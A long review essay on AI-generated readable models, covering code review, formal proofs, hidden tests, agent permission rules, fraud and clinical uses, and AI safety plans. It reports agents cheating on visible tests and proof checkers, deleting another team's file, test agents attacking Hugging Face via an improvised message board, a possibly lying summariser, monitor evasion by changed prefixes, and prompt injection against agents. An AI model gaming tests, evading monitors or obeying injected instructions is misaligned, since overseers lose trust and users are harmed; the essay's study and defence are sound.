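Beginners have even more trouble understanding code written by a language model. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), they understood it in only 52 of 160 tasks, and they failed more often when the code had bugs.

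Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not make them more careful. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The label made them look at complex code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure whether the reviewers found more faults. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) describes another experiment with randomly assigned labels, in which the code author's seniority biased reviewers but a note about AI use did not. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that evidence on how readily people approve AI-written changes is still limited.

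The files in the eye-tracking experiment averaged 77 lines, and the professionals had up to 10 minutes for each. At 10 minutes per 77 lines, a reviewer would need about 108 hours to read LeaPR's 50,000 lines once, not counting the time to read the trees.

### Can developers make generated models easier to read?

One remedy is to penalize a model's size during training, as CORELS does by adding a penalty for each rule. In the experiments with alien rules, one new concept took people about as much extra time as five or six lines, which suggests that the penalty should depend on what the developer adds. A penalty on lines alone might also lead a language model to pack more conditions into each line.

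Splitting a program into small named parts lets people read one part at a time. Someone who maintains the program for years would also learn the names. The participants who were slowed down by names had little chance to get used to them, because each question was about a different alien. A bigger concern is that modular programs can grow far beyond what anyone will read. Poesia and Sampaio credit modularity for the size of their models, which they believe are among the largest programs that AI has written entirely on its own.

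Developers can also refactor a program, reorganizing it without changing what it does. They might merge duplicate rules, delete dead code and correct misleading names, then run the old and new versions on the same inputs to look for differences.

The constructability proposal depends on people reviewing the code, so its programs have to stay manageable as they improve. Its example is Stockfish, a chess engine that used no deep learning before 2020. Developers tested each proposed change automatically, and Stockfish's rating rose by more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent should score about 98% against them.

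Stockfish is good evidence that a program can improve greatly without getting much longer. But chess has fixed rules and a clear measure of success. Code can also become harder to understand without getting longer, if developers replace simple lines with obscure ones. In the proposal's image-recognition prototype, Claude's description of visual features got steadily longer as it saw more pictures. The proposal suggests having Claude refactor the description periodically, but doesn't report a test of this.

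Language models can also read the code for people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the models had found problems in the papers' code, which one scientist thought a human reviewer wouldn't have opened. Another agreed with a model that a check was missing, but hadn't read all the code and so couldn't be sure the check wasn't somewhere else. A third used Claude Code to check the AI reviewer's findings.

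If a model points to a faulty line, a person can often confirm the fault without trusting the model. But if it reports that 50,000 lines are fine, the person has to trust it or read them all. That trust can be misplaced. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. For bugs that required specialized knowledge, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the subject and the model family. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known interest rates, and in all five runs the reviewing model raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

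Each of these tests used only five functions, so the rates are rough. Using a different model to review the code may help, but models from different companies can still miss the same things. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that language models may favor work similar to their own, so a reviewing model that resembles the one that wrote the code may be too lenient.

Conventional checking software avoids the need to trust another language model, but it checks only the properties people specify. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used such software to audit 174 readable controllers that language models had written for rolling hot steel. All of them passed the main safety checks, but the best controller stalled under some new conditions. The audit missed this because no check required a controller to make progress.

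## What can be checked or proved about a generated model before it is used?

Reviewers miss faults when they read code, and tests cover only the inputs someone tries. A proof can cover every input in a stated range. How hard the proof is to produce depends mostly on the form of the generated model.

A decision tree is the easiest form to check. Each path ends in a fixed prediction, so software can list and check every path. A tree with at most ten yes-or-no questions per path has at most 1,024 paths. If a hospital requires that the tree's prediction never be "send home" for a patient with low blood oxygen, the software can check whether such a patient could follow any path with that ending. Controllers are harder to check because their actions affect later inputs, so Bastani and colleagues needed to use the game's physics to prove that a tree never loses at their simplified Pong.

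In a weighted rule set, several rules can match at once, and 20 rules can match in up to about a million combinations. An engineer can give the rules and a requirement to a constraint solver such as Z3, which searches for an input that breaks the requirement, usually without trying every combination. The solver finds such an input, called a counterexample, proves that none exists, or gives up.

The owner might require that the two spam rules from the first section never flag a message without a link. Only the second rule, which adds 0.9 if a new sender mentions a prize, can match such a message. The total starts at −1, so it can reach at most −0.1. This is below the threshold of zero, so the requirement holds. If the rule added 1.1 instead, the solver would return a counterexample in which a new sender mentions a prize without including a link.

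### Bounding a formula

For a formula, software can calculate the range of possible outputs. Consider an invented rule for a drug dose in milligrams, for patients who weigh 40 to 120 kg and are 18 to 90 years old:

dose = 2 × weight − 0.5 × age

The first term lies between 80 and 240 and the second between 9 and 45. The dose therefore lies between 80 − 45 = 35 and 240 − 9 = 231. If the limit is 200, the rule violates it, and a patient aged 18 who weighs 120 kg is a counterexample. A cap fixes this:

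dose = min(200, 2 × weight − 0.5 × age)

Now the dose can't exceed 200, whatever the rest of the formula does.

This method, interval arithmetic, never misses a violation but can raise false alarms. For example, it would bound "weight − weight" between −80 and 80 because it treats the two weights as if they could differ. A solver that treats them as the same number would get zero.

The proof doesn't cover wrong inputs. Suppose a 20-year-old patient weighs 45 kg, and a nurse enters the weight in pounds, as 99. The rule then gives 188 mg instead of 80 mg, and no check fails because both the weight and the dose are within the permitted ranges. The limit could also be too high, for example if the drug is dangerous at 150 mg. The proof also doesn't show that the dose is high enough to work, since a rule that always gave a dose of zero would satisfy the limit.

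### Auditing controllers for a steel mill

Siboni and colleagues applied such checks to steel-rolling controllers. Each controller runs a simulated mill, which thins a hot slab by passing it between rollers up to 25 times. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The reward depends mainly on finishing in few passes with the right temperature and grain size.

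In each round of the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed three strategies, picked one and wrote it as a Python function. The simulator ran the function on eight scenarios and returned a breakdown of the reward, which showed the model what to improve. The researchers ran 52 separate searches totaling 730 rounds. Half of the searches found their best controller by the fourth round, but for a fixed budget, running searches of 10 to 20 rounds still worked better than making many one-round attempts.

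| Measure | Simple hand-written controller | Best generated controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the 8 search scenarios | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Reward on 81 test scenarios | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| Average temperature error | 38.8 K | 7.7 K |
| Force or torque violations in the 81 scenarios | 4 | 13 |
| Finished jobs in 42 unfamiliar scenarios | 40 | 37 |

The hand-written controller had only three rules, so an engineer could probably have narrowed the gap in reward. Siboni and colleagues didn't compare the generated controllers with a neural network.

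A simulated job takes less than a second, so the mill could also try several controllers in simulation on each new job and use the best. The researchers used half of the 81 scenarios to choose four controllers that complemented one another. On the other half, the four together scored 64.7, compared with 60.6 for the best single controller. Four controllers chosen on all 81 scenarios finished 41 of the 42 unfamiliar jobs. This approach requires an accurate simulator, and reviewers have to read four programs instead of one.

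The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and had five parts:

1. Static checks look for problems such as forbidden operations and possible division by zero, without running the code.
2. Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs.
3. A list of 11 requirements defines safe and sensible behavior.
4. Z3 tries to prove requirements for all inputs within set ranges.
5. Tests on 207 inputs, nearly all random, cover what Z3 can't handle.

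Z3 proved that none of the 174 controllers ever makes the slab too thin, exceeds the limit on a single reduction or requests a negative reduction. The proofs rely on separate software that gives the controller a list of allowed reductions and enforces it, and they work by showing that everything on the list is safe. The list does the same job as the cap in the dose rule. It would protect the mill from a bad controller too, so the proofs don't show that the controllers themselves are good.

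Tests of other requirements showed that 92 of the controllers never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature. But no requirement limited the force or torque that resulted from an action, so the audit couldn't detect the best controller's 13 violations.

The audit software also had faults. It wrongly flagged 22 controllers and, more dangerously, produced false proofs. One requirement was that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction. When the software couldn't translate a line that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value, and so it "proved" this requirement for 63 controllers, including the best one. But with a target of 5 mm, the best controller requested a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab and only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. The random tests missed this too. For another requirement, the software compared a fixed formula with itself, and so "proved"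 the requirement for all 174 controllers. The corrected version proved it for 98.

The same flaw in the best controller's code caused the stall that the audit missed. The controller finishes a slab in one pass if the remaining reduction is no larger than the largest allowed one, but allowed reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm. In one job, 3.400015 mm remained and the largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm, so the controller skipped the finishing pass and requested 0.5 mm. The mill ignores requests below 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the controller repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

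To remedy this, Siboni and colleagues suggest a one-line rule that the controller must request at least 1 mm if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass. The 0.7 mm request also breaks this rule, so checking it could have exposed the flaw without anyone testing unfamiliar jobs.

### Can language models write programs with proofs?

Longer programs need more general methods. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into three parts: the code, a specification of what it should do, and a proof that it does. In the languages Dafny and Verus, the program's author adds hints and a solver completes the proof. In Lean, the author builds the proof from explicit steps, and a small trusted program checks them.

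Language models have become much better at writing these proofs. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, the best model on the VeriContest benchmark, proved 13.95% of the benchmark's Rust programs correct on the first attempt, given the code and the specification. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed for 1,007 programs in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

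The conditions differed, since Opus 5.5 worked in Lean instead of Verus and could revise its proofs. But when the researchers gave it the benchmark's Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it failed on only one, so Lean alone doesn't explain the improvement. Cheaper models have improved too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort or above, for about 50 cents each.

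Harder code is still difficult to verify automatically. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a system that settled all 189 tasks in an older benchmark but proved only 52.7% of 2,000 new statements about Rust programs within 30 minutes each. These proofs must account for details such as numbers too large for the computer's format. Language models wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

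A proof that a program meets its specification shows little if the specification is weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it. They also reran an earlier method for writing verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no stated requirement for the result. The verifier had still checked other properties, such as that the programs finish. In the researchers' own system, every program had to satisfy a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

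Writing a correct specification is now often the harder part. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from software projects. As measured by hidden tests, it solved 85.0% unaided and an average of 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other language models, and those that failed usually covered just part of the behavior the fix required. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) started from plain-language requests and produced verified programs that matched them in 44.5% to 80.0% of cases, depending on the dataset. It did best where the requests already named the functions and described their behavior.

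Specifications should be easier to write for many generated models, because the important requirement may be a single line, such as a maximum dose. But nobody can write a formal definition of spam, so a proof can establish that a spam filter never flags messages from the owner's address book, but its accuracy on all other messages has to be measured with tests.

### Tests that the builder can see

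Random tests are good evidence about a program that was written without seeing them. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 300 such tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if a builder model writes 100 such programs with unrelated faults and keeps one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, even though every program is wrong on 1% of inputs. Search loops that keep the best-scoring program have this problem even if the builder is honest.

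A builder that can read the tests can cheat by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan's highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to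 7.8%. The scenarios also include other kinds of cheating, such as freeing up space by deleting a file that another team needs, so these rates don't directly predict how often a builder model would cheat when writing a classifier.

Developers can keep some tests hidden and use them only once, after the builder has finished. Crude cheating is also easy to spot in a short generated model, because a reader would notice a list of memorized answers. But hidden tests can be too weak. When Ma and colleagues had a language model search for inputs on which the accepted fixes failed and the correct ones worked, the share of problems counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

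Agents can try to cheat a proof checker too, for instance by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient assumption. Ganguly and colleagues therefore have a separate agent write each theorem statement, freeze the statement before the proof begins, and allow only approved assumptions.

### Restricting the code

An untrustworthy builder could hide faults in code that looks ordinary. Developers can make faults, whether deliberate or accidental, easier to find by limiting what the code may contain. For example, the C coding standard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory bans recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through others). It also requires a fixed upper limit on how many times a loop can repeat, except for a main loop that waits for requests. Developers set such limits because no software can determine for every possible program whether it will finish.

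```
while error > 0.01:      improve the estimate
repeat at most 20 times: improve the estimate
```

A loop that runs until the error falls to 0.01 might run forever. If the loop is limited to 20 steps, it must end as long as each step does, and a solver can treat it as 20 copies of the same step. But the error may still be above 0.01 after 20 steps, so the program also needs a safe response for that case.

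Further restrictions on the code would have made the steel controllers easier to check. They could use only two mathematical libraries, but Z3 still couldn't handle many of their array operations or calls to helper functions, so the requirements that involved these had to be checked with random tests. Banning helper functions would make the code easier to translate but harder to read. Banning only recursion is a better compromise, because the checking software can then replace every call with the helper's code.

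How much such limits matter depends on the task. Ganguly and colleagues used a restricted form of Rust that excluded hash tables (a common way to look up stored data) and other features. They chose programming problems with simple inputs and outputs, and 2,045 of the 2,356 solutions they attempted passed their tests and translated correctly into Lean.

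## Which safety tasks could transparent generated models handle?

It is easy to check that a program respects a maximum drug dose, but not that it correctly recognizes manipulative messages. Four criteria help to tell whether a generated model suits a task:

- The inputs keep their meaning. A temperature reading will mean the same thing next year, but a slang word may not.
- People can check the answers, using labels or what happens later.
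- The cost of an error is tolerable, or something else limits the damage.
- Few people gain by evading the rules. A spammer who learns that a filter looks for "prize" can write "pr1ze".

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence below.

| Task | Inputs | Outcomes | Cost of error | Evasion | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting archived messages by format | Fixed | Easy to sample | Low | None | Good |
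| Limiting an agent's actions | Stable | Mostly checkable | Can be high | Strong | Good for actions, poor for content |
| Filtering software logs | Stable between updates | Often checkable | Low for a first pass | Only by attackers | Good for faults, fair for attacks |
| Filtering content | Shifting | Often disputed | Low for a first pass | Strong | Fair for a first pass |
| Clinical risk scores | Fairly stable | Checkable, but affected by treatment | High unless a doctor decides | Little | Good as advice |
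| Fraud | Shifting | Late and incomplete | Depends on the payment | Strong | Fair, alongside other systems |
| Credit | Fairly stable | Late and incomplete | High for the applicant | Some | Fair |
| Controlling equipment | Stable | Checkable in a simulator | High without separate limits | None | Good with limits |

### Text patterns in an investigation of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face, coordinating on a message board they had improvised. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how they sorted about 1.2 million entries from the board.

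They worked with AI agents to write regular expressions, which are text patterns like the one in the spam program that looks for "claim" or "win" before "prize". This was easy because the agents on the board had adopted prefixes for their messages. For example, a message that began with "zzASK" counted as a question, and one that began with "zzHOLD" counted as coordination.

The patterns assigned about 93% of the entries to one of six types. Most entries (1,048,169) were pieces of 5,855 files. Another 37,597 shared information or ideas, and 19,327 were questions or requests. Other patterns marked features such as replies and cryptographic signatures.

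The investigators could check the file patterns well because software put the pieces in order and tried to decode them. This worked for 4,489 files, and most of the other 1,366 showed clear signs of being damaged or incomplete. For the other types, the investigators looked for mistakes in samples of matched and unmatched messages, but they report no error rate. AI agents had written most of the details, and the investigators had no time to inspect every pattern, so they weren't fully confident that the patterns worked as intended. They expected the category for automated logs to be far from complete. They left 81,751 entries unclassified instead of adding less reliable patterns.

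Wijk and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They distrusted its summaries because it made errors they didn't notice for some time, and because it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make that agent's behavior look too innocent. They also couldn't rule out that it was lying, since copies of it had taken part in the attack.

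Kumar and colleagues suggest that the investigators used patterns instead of having a model classify the messages because of this bias. The investigators don't give that reason, and they did use models to classify messages by project, which required context that the patterns couldn't capture. That classifier couldn't reliably separate attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring software, so the investigators merged the two categories.

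The patterns could therefore identify a message's format, but nothing the investigators tried reliably identified its purpose. The messages were also unusually easy to detect, because the agents wanted other agents to recognize them and didn't know about the patterns. If a live monitor used the same patterns, agents could evade it by changing their prefixes.

### Permission rules for agents

An agent that handles email or payments acts by calling tools, such as a function that sends money. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Permission rules limit the damage by checking every tool call, much like the code that blocked illegal moves in games.

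In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new rules for each task. It sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email can't influence it. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the rules are, in outline:

```
first:  list the recent transactions
then:   send money, but only to someone who sent money last week,
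        and only the amount that this person sent
```

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether the rules would allow any series of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They compared the rules with a simple list of tools the agent may use.

| Benchmark | Attacks tested | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks) | 949 | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
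| Toolathlon (long tasks) | 212 | 32% | 65% |

Depending on the model, agents completed only 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 short tasks with the rules than without them. But writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds per short task, about two thirds of the total time.

84% of the successful attacks on long tasks depended on meaning. One attacker tried to turn a job candidate's rejection into "strong hire" in a summary the agent was supposed to write. A rule can restrict the agent to writing that one file, but code can't check whether the summary is accurate. Other failures came from mistakes in the rules. In one case, the language model got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter unrestricted.

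Some tasks need new permissions partway through. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more, and a constraint solver checks whether each change would allow anything the old rules forbade. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect automatically, and the other 6% need approval. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when software approved every change. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. These rates aren't comparable with Sapien's, because Shi and colleagues planted real attacks and the agent ignored most of them even without rules.

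Sapien works without anyone reading its rules, so their readability helps little unless someone investigates a failure. Its main advantage is that code enforces the rules exactly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) emphasizes that this guarantee depends on the rules being correct.

### Filtering logs and content

Software writes its logs in fixed formats, which makes them suitable for rules. In *LogSemFuse* (2026), a language model examines groups of similar log sessions and proposes rules, for example that certain events occur in a certain order or that one event repeats too often. Software discards the rules that fail validation, and the rest run as code. An update that changes the log format can break these rules.

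Security teams also use rules to search logs for signs of intruders. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) used language models to turn published security reports into rules in Sigma, a standard format. All the generated rules had a correct condition for combining the search terms, but that doesn't help if the terms themselves are wrong. According to *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), general-purpose models often write plausible Sigma rules that fail format checks or assume the wrong log source. Using the wrong log source is more dangerous than a format error, which a check catches immediately, because the rule may never raise an alarm and the security team may assume there are no intruders.

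The spam rules that a language model wrote for Kumar and colleagues worked well on text messages, but the people who wrote those messages had never seen the rules. Once a filter is in use, spammers can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

### Clinical scores and calculators

Doctors already use short checklists to estimate risk, so a generated one can fit into their work without new software. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar describe AgentScore, a method for generating such checklists, in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026). GPT-5 proposes yes-or-no rules from summary statistics, without seeing any patient's record. Software discards rules that predict poorly or overlap too much, and a second model rejects those that make no medical sense. A third model then assembles the remaining rules into a checklist, which software tests on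 held-out patients.

One checklist predicts death from cystic fibrosis. Its measure of lung function is how much air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person.

```
1 point:  lung function has fallen at least 15% from its five-year best
1 point:  lung function is at most 50%
1 point:  lung function is at most 30%
1 point:  intravenous antibiotics for 15 days in the hospital or 20 at home
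high risk: 2 points or more
```

A reader can see from the checklist that anyone with lung function of 30% or less gets two points, which is enough to be classed as high risk. A common guideline uses roughly that threshold alone, so the checklist keeps the guideline and adds other ways to qualify as high risk. However, the paper gives the prediction period as one year in one place and three years in another, so a reader can't tell which applies.

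Across eight hospital tasks, the checklists averaged an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.62 for an older method that also gives every rule one point. Checklists that a language model wrote without the statistical checks reached only 0.59. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also trained AgentScore on British cystic fibrosis patients and tested it on Canadian ones, where it did better than existing guidelines. They didn't compare AgentScore with a neural network.

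They then showed 18 clinicians AgentScore's checklists and those of an older method, and told them to assume both were equally accurate. Two thirds preferred AgentScore's overall and 6% preferred the older method's. This supports the claim that the checklists are convenient, but nobody has tested whether they improve care. An AUC of 0.71 means the checklist ranks patients in the wrong order fairly often, so a doctor should still make the decision. The doctor also needs to watch for errors like the one about asthma and pneumonia, because treatment affects the outcomes in hospital records.

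Generated rules could fill in the inputs to existing clinical calculators, whose formulas don't need a new model. CLIPPER's generated functions already find values such as sodium levels in patients' notes fairly accurately.

### Fraud and credit decisions

According to *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026), fixed rules have proved inadequate against fraudsters who keep changing their tactics. Rules may still be useful when added to a conventional detector, which Qu, Wang and colleagues tried at eBay in *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026). Three language models read a summary of a detector built from decision trees, including which features it underused, and proposed rules for fraud the detector might miss.

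Software gave each useful rule a lift, which is roughly the fraud rate among the transactions it matches divided by the rate among comparable transactions. The detector's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, changes as follows:

new odds = old odds × the lifts of all matching rules

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If a rule with a lift of 2 matches, the odds double to 18 to 1 and the score rises to about 0.95. Switching the rules off restores the original detector.

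On an experimental detector, the rules found 2.3 percentage points more of the fraud at the same precision. Training the detector further on recent data instead made it 7.7 points worse, even with careful tuning. Qu and colleagues also replayed past transactions through an older production detector. Rules frozen after one month raised its precision by an average of 5.6 points over the next seven months, at the same recall. These results are encouraging, but eBay hadn't deployed the rules, so fraudsters had no chance to react to them.

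The result is only partly readable because the main experiment averaged the scores from 25 rule sets and the underlying detector contained 2,719 trees. The researchers also didn't test whether a conventional rule-finding algorithm would have done as well.

Another difficulty is that a company may learn a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it later, and it never learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026). *SR-Fraud*, their study of payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, included a sudden burst of 206 frauds. A language model that compared each payment with the user's recent history caught 38 percentage points more of them than a conventional model trained earlier. Periodic retraining improved the conventional model by only 9 points. Adding rules that a language model had proposed and software had checked increased the 38-point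 advantage to 42 points, so most of the gain came from using a language model at run time.

Lenders have a similar problem with labels, because they only see whether the applicants they approve repay. Applicants also have a reason to game the rules, though some ways of doing this, such as paying off debts, make them safer borrowers. The credit model that Butler and colleagues built from Claude Haiku 4.5's features misjudged nearly a third of applicants, so a lender using it could explain a refusal that was still wrong.

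### Controllers for physical equipment

A thermostat's readings keep their meaning and nobody is trying to fool it. A generated controller can also be very simple. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling research, describes a system that automatically designs proportional-integral controllers from a description of a building. These compute

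output = a × current error + b × sum of past errors

where the error might be how far a room is below its target temperature. Engineers need to check only the two numbers, a and b, and can add a cap on the output.

That system and the steel-rolling controllers that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote were tested in simulation. The best steel controller sometimes broke force or torque limits, so a real mill would need separate software to enforce them. The same review reports energy savings of 47.9% in a real office, but a language model ran the controls itself there, so the result isn't evidence about generated controllers. A language model in that role needs limits too. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) cautions that the model's training doesn't guarantee that it will respect what the equipment can handle.

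### What does not fit

Rules are bad at detecting intent, because the same words or actions can serve different purposes. An employee who downloads the customer database may be making a backup or stealing it. A rule can flag the download, but someone has to find out why it happened.

Novel harms are hard to stop with a rule that lists what to block. A rule that lists what to allow can stop an unforeseen attack if the attack needs an action that isn't on the list. Permission rules work better for agents' actions than filters do for content, because a developer can list the tools needed to issue a refund, but nobody can list every acceptable message.

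This advantage is weaker for long, open-ended work. If a user asks an agent to "handle my inbox", Sapien has to allow almost anything one might do with email. For "complete my to-do list", it can leave some of the rules until the agent has read the list, but then anyone who can edit the list can influence those rules. A research project that lasts months would need rules added many times, and each addition could introduce a mistake or give an attacker another opening.

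### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A filter can act only when its score is clearly high or low and send the rest to a larger model or a person. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar division for content moderation, in which language models handle easy cases quickly but write out reasons to help a human expert decide when intent is ambiguous or the case depends on cultural context.

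Out of 1,000 questions from bank customers, the rules from Kovács and colleagues would answer about 610 and get about 15 of those wrong. If a strong language model answered the other 390 with its usual accuracy of about 98%, it would get about 8 wrong. Together they would make about 23 errors, compared with 20 if the language model answered everything, but they would use 61% fewer calls to the language model. The number of errors would be higher if the leftover questions are harder than average.

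Rare harms need more care. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the larger model catches 90% of the harmful messages it sees and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| Decision | Messages | Harmful | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules allow | 88,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Rules block | 600 | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| Larger model decides | 11,400 | 360 | 36 | 110 |
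| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 96 | 130 |

The rules settle 88.6% of the messages. But 60 of the 96 missed messages never reach the larger model, so even a perfect larger model couldn't catch them. An attacker who learns the rules can exploit this by writing messages that the rules confidently allow.

SR-Fraud is meant for a similar arrangement, in which rules and a conventional model screen every payment and a language model reviews the unclear ones. But Tan and colleagues ran each system on all 16,140 test payments, so their results don't show how much fraud the first stage would have let through.

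The operator can look for such misses by sending a random sample of the allowed messages to the larger model. In the example, a 1% sample is 880 messages and contains 0.6 harmful ones on average, so more than half of such samples would contain none. A 10% sample would contain about 6, but it would add 8,800 messages to the 11,400 that the larger model already reads.

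## Would replacing frontier models with generated transparent ones reduce catastrophic risk?

A readable fraud rule can save a company money, but nobody expects it to prevent a catastrophe. Some AI safety researchers hope for much more from transparent models. They worry that frontier models, the most capable general ones, could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and they want readable programs to take over these models' work. The case for doing so depends on four premises:

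1. The danger comes mainly from opaque, general systems.
2. Transparent, narrow systems can do enough of the valuable work.
3. People can check these systems well enough to trust them.
4. People would then use them instead of frontier models.

### Four plans

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) relies on narrow tasks rather than readable code. People would get the benefits of general AI from many services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or developing a new service. No single agent would need broad, long-term goals, but any service could still be an opaque network.

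Segerie and Gédéon proposed constructability in 2024 as a way to write such services in plain code. After each error, a language model proposes an edit to a readable program, and reviewers accept or reject it, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network's weights. Small networks could do a few narrow jobs at first. The system would learn in a simulation before release and not afterward, so reviewers could read everything it can do. If a program meant to catch cobras started breeding them, reviewers should be able to see that in the code.

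The builder model would be a strong programmer with no guarantee of safety, so it would stay boxed in a lab, and only audited code would leave. A multinational agreement would require all powerful AI to stay boxed too. Segerie and Gédéon admit that this coordination looks unstable and the world doesn't seem to be heading toward it, but they consider it necessary under any plan. They also set aside "deep deception", which usually means deception that arises from harmless-looking parts working together. The only defense they know is formal proof inside giant simulations, and they think people probably overestimate the problem.

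They have sketched three paths, with their own ratings:

| Path | What it would produce | Feasibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Many small plain-code AIs that work together | Very feasible | Very safe, but unstable in the very long run |
| Liberation | A plain-code AI stronger than the model that wrote it | Feasible | Unsafe, but could lead to a stable outcome |
| Guided meditation | An existing model, gradually taken apart and rebuilt as code | Very hard | Fairly safe |

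They describe the plan as armchair reasoning and think their argument for its safety is weaker than their argument that it could work.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also want proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms and that AI rewrite these as proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Powerful chips everywhere would run only this kind of code. AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI.

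Guaranteed Safe AI can leave the frontier model in place. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can stay opaque, but people have to trust the world model, so ideally they could read it. One suggestion is to have language models write it as a program, much as they write simulators for games.

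### What has Guaranteed Safe AI delivered?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with a £59 million program that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple directed it at first. The original goal was to show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

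ARIA has since moved away from that goal. In late 2025 it canceled its search for a team to develop specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to modeling and verification software. The program's overview, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that this progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The program now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

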